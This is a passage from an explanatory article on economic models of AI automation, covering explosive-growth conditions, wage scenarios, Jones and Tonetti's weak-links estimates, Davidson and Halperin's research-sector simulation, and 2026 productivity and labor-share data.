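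A fixed 5% resource share hardly changes this. In the Cobb-Douglas condition from the 2017 model, if φ is −2, capital's exponent in research, κ, has to exceed only 0.15. Growth before the Industrial Revolution may have followed similar mathematics. In a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, population grows in proportion to output and a larger population has more ideas, so growth accelerates over a million years. Population growth plays the role in that model that growth in the number of machines would play under automation.

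A hard resource limit makes more difference, assuming resources and other inputs are gross complements. Output eventually grows only as fast as the technology for using resources improves, and if λ is below 1 − φ, growth slows even though machines do everything. But the slowdown may come late. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, growth keeps accelerating until resources account for a third of income.

### Wages

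The wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise even as the labor share approaches zero. The table summarizes the scenarios in Trammell and Korinek's 2025 text, for which they assume that capital grows faster than population and that new technology improves machines once machines can replace labor in production.

| What machines automate | Long-run growth | Labor share | Wages |
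|---|---|---|---|
| Production, imperfect gross substitutes | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Type I explosion |
| Production, perfect substitutes | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Production of machines, with σ = 1 in consumer goods | Type I explosion | Unclear | Type I explosion |
| Production, 5% resource share, imperfect gross substitutes | Higher | Falls to zero | Unclear |
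| Production, 5% resource share, perfect substitutes | Higher | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
| Research, λ below 1 − φ | Higher | As in production | As in production |
| Research, λ equal to 1 − φ | Type I explosion | As in production | As in production |
| Research, λ above 1 − φ | Type II explosion | As in production | As in production |
| Research, with a ceiling on parallel work | Higher | As in production | As in production |
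| Research, with creative destruction | Unclear | As in production | As in production |
| Both, in most cases | Type II explosion | As in production | As in production |

The research rows also cover full automation under a hard resource limit. Fully automating both sectors may not cause a Type II explosion if resources have a fixed share and research returns are very weak.

Robots affect wages much as immigration does. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the country has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other and existing workers earn more in total, though those who compete most directly with immigrants may lose. Robots that are imperfect substitutes for workers are like immigrants with different skills, and the number of robots grows explosively.

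Scarce resources make wage growth less likely, because more machines have to share the same land and minerals. With a resource share of 5% and all progress going into machines, wages rise only if σ is below 20. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, each worker can replace an ever smaller fraction of a machine as machines improve. The return on capital levels off, so wages fall toward zero.

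Wages can also fall without a resource limit. Suppose one sector uses only robots and the other combines workers with equipment. As robots improve, investors move capital out of the equipment that makes workers productive. If α is one third in the second sector, wages rise only if that sector's technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) trace wages on the way to full automation. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Wages initially rise, as in the 2017 model. Once labor is as plentiful in the remaining tasks as machines are in the automated ones, extra workers have to compete with machines directly, and the wage drops to the return on a unit of capital.

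In their simulations, σ is 0.5 and machines perform 61% of tasks at the start. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year again yields growth of about 2% in both wages and output. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. Wages end up roughly two thirds below their starting level, while output growth settles at 18% a year. That growth rate depends on households saving 56% of output, far more than people save now.

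Wages can recover if some tasks remain for people. In another scenario, rapid automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and by about the ninth year enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again. In these simulations, workers move between tasks immediately, whereas *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models displaced workers' search for new jobs.

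Trammell and Korinek accept the initial rise in wages but doubt that past data can determine the later fall. If workers' tasks counted twice as much in production and workers were twice as productive in them, the two changes would cancel out with σ at 0.5, and the model would fit the same history. After full automation, the two changes would multiply, making the final wage four times as high. In Korinek and Suh's example, that would put it above the starting wage.

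People may also choose to keep humans in some jobs, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek add childcare, sport and the arts as examples. They also compare workers with horses: motor vehicles took over most of what horses did, but total spending on horses has since risen and fallen with technology and taste without approaching zero.

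## 2026: Models fitted to data, and what the economy shows so far

Estimating when any of these scenarios might happen requires estimates of how fast automation advances and how tightly the remaining human tasks limit output. Two papers from 2026 provide such estimates and reach very different results. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth takes decades to explode even if machines improve very quickly, while Davidson and Halperin simulate a singularity within six years.

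### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti first measure how much American growth between 1950 and 2023 depended on automation. They use a task model like the one from 2017, with σ at 0.3, but let machines and people improve at different rates. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The switch itself saves nothing at that moment, so in one sense automation contributes nothing to growth. The gain comes later, because the task now improves at the pace of machines instead of the pace of people. This gives

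TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' advantage

The machines' advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline combines people's improvement with other sources of productivity, such as better allocation of resources.

In official statistics, TFP in private business grew 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate, the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, to separate the other two terms. No agency records this rate, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. It estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies an automation rate of 1.7% a year.

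The labor multiplier C, which measures each worker's effective productivity, grew by 2.3% a year. When firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this alone raises C by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year, which leaves roughly −0.1% for the baseline. The machines' advantage therefore has to account for all of TFP growth, so it must be about 3.6 percentage points a year.

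Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped spreading in 1950. Machines keep improving as fast as they really did, but only at the tasks they already performed. Cost disease shrinks the capital share to almost zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42%, so the machines' improvements affect less and less of the economy. Annual TFP growth is about 1.0 percentage point lower than it actually was, a reduction of 87%.

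| Assumption | Baseline, at most | Machines' advantage, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | Near zero |

A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. The figures are limits because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

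The result holds for a wide range of values for σ, but not if the automation rate is far off. If the true rate were half as high, machines would have done about 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, and the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. An error of that size is plausible, because a language model estimated how people worked in the 1950s. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. That version put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more in every sector, but by March the minimum was about 3.

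### Two simulations of the future

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Better ideas improve machines, firms automate more tasks, output rises, and a constant fraction of the larger output pays for more research. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so ideas get harder to find quickly. In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have across private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The most recent figures come from a presentation that Jones gave in May 2026:

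| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Later growth | 2.6% by about 2075 | 13% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 15% higher by about 2075 | 3.2 times as high by 2040 |

The March version gave 2.5% for 2075 and just under 10% for 2040. In the fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. The dates aren't literal, since the American economy did not start growing at 4.7% in 2020. In the simulation, income becomes infinite somewhat under 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers.

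Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas:

F = λ/(1 − φ) × [h + m × s/(1 − s)]

Here, 1% more ideas makes people h% better and machines m% better at their tasks, and s is the long-run capital share. Growth explodes when F is above 1. In the March version, λ/(1 − φ) is one third, h is 0.5 and s is about 0.36. F is then 0.95 if machines improve as they have in the past (m = 4.13), and 2.06 if they improve like computers (m = 9.96).

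The slow simulation is therefore just short of an explosion. With the population growing at 1% a year, its long-run growth rate is 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19%, although the economy takes centuries to approach it. F also depends heavily on the automation rate, which came from ChatGPT, and halving that rate would take the slow simulation well below the threshold.

A gradual acceleration could still be dangerous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could make its harms arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that excels at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab long before AI had automated most of the economy.

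Jones's May presentation includes a rough estimate of what preventing deaths from AI would be worth. US policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If AI posed that risk over two decades, removing it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. The estimate leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk.

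### How much the weak links hold back

A simpler calculation often accompanies the case for slow growth. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at it, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in cognitive work that makes up a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19%, although they report 18%.

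The formula assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work stay idle. If a third of the economy's inputs were freed and moved to the remaining tasks at unchanged productivity, those tasks would have 50% more inputs. Output would rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.19, a gain of about 78%. This estimate is generous because it assumes former office workers could do electricians' jobs, and even replace machines, without any loss of productivity. But 19% is too low beyond the short run, since workers displaced by earlier machines eventually found other work.

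Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from the published version of Jones's essay, in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. If all the freed inputs moved to other tasks, the gain would be about 138%.

Individual jobs also have weak links. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones argues that radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating one task makes their other work more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job.

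Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. AI might also change the research process, raising φ by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries and λ by helping them choose better experiments. Software agents might also accumulate as a digital workforce, relieving the shortage of human labor.

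The point about φ and λ is the hardest to answer with historical data, because no past machine could search the scientific literature and propose the next experiment. The point about incentives is weaker, because firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical automation rate already reflects those efforts. Since software already counts as capital, a digital workforce would matter only if it could do tasks that only people can do in the model.

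Jones and Tonetti haven't replied to Coey directly. Their March version, dated 18 days after his post, added the fast simulation, which drops the assumption that AI will follow the historical average. That version kept a single stock of ideas, so progress in AI still can't speed up AI research in particular.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the model's logic but disputes the timing. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once robots reach that level, σ between human and automated tasks would matter much less, because the remaining weak links would be things such as energy. The blogger notes that a later version of the paper uses a σ of 0.2, which makes weak links even more restrictive while people remain essential.

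Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of the recent progress in AI. But that progress has been fastest in cognitive work, and Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after vehicles first completed DARPA's desert race.

### Research sectors that speed each other up

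Coey suggested separating AI ideas from other ideas. Davidson and Halperin do this in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper with Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Their model has a network of research sectors, and progress in one can make the others more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

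Automation strengthens two feedback loops in this network. The technological loop runs directly from one research sector to another. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome ideas getting harder to find.

A made-up example shows why the links matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total gain levels off at 5%. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in software also improves hardware by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in hardware improves software by 0.5%. The route through hardware adds 0.25%, so each 1% improvement in software now leads to a further 1.05%. The rounds therefore grow, and the two sectors together sustain an explosion that neither could sustain alone.

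Davidson and Halperin calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. When machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

Much of the gap between this result and Jones and Tonetti's arises because Davidson and Halperin begin with software research already fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti simulate the decades of automation that come first. The two papers also differ on how hard ideas are to find. Jones and Tonetti apply a φ of −2 to all research, based on estimates for the whole economy. A separate software sector can have much higher returns to research, and Trammell and Korinek's figures for software are high enough to produce an explosion without contributions from other sectors.

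Weak links matter in both papers. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 makes the last few human tasks very restrictive, and firms automate them slowly. In Davidson and Halperin's model, an explosion depends on fast automation if there are bottlenecks. The six-year figure is therefore little help in predicting when an explosion would start unless we also know when AI will be able to do all of software research.

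### Productivity and income shares in 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests for whether computing was about to cause explosive growth. If information technology and other inputs are gross substitutes, cheaper computers should raise capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, and productivity growth should accelerate. He concluded from the tests that a singularity was not near.

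More recent figures on computers support the same conclusion. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing power multiplied over the same period, but its price fell faster than its quantity grew, as expected if σ is below 1. The data mostly predate the current boom in AI investment, so they are better evidence about ordinary computers than about machines that could replace workers.

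Productivity growth has not risen sharply either. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an increase in output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The increase was at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Labor's share of income has fallen, as one would expect from automation. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Higher profits from market power would have the same effect, so the fall alone is weak evidence of automation.

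These figures suggest that AI has not yet transformed growth, but they can't rule out a growth explosion that begins in research. Software is such a small part of GDP that even 50% annual growth in its output would directly add only about one percentage point to total growth. Businesses also need time to reorganize around a new technology. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that language models spread only recently, and that any lasting effects would probably take years to appear in output or productivity data.

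Even decades of data might not show whether growth will explode. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3% of tasks look the same for 75 years. Growth then explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second.

The amount of research that machines can do unaided would be a more direct sign. Davidson and Halperin's six years begin only once machines do all software research, which AI laboratories would see in their own work before it showed up in productivity statistics. Testing may slow research less in software than in medicine, because researchers can often test a software idea by running a program, while a new drug needs years of trials.
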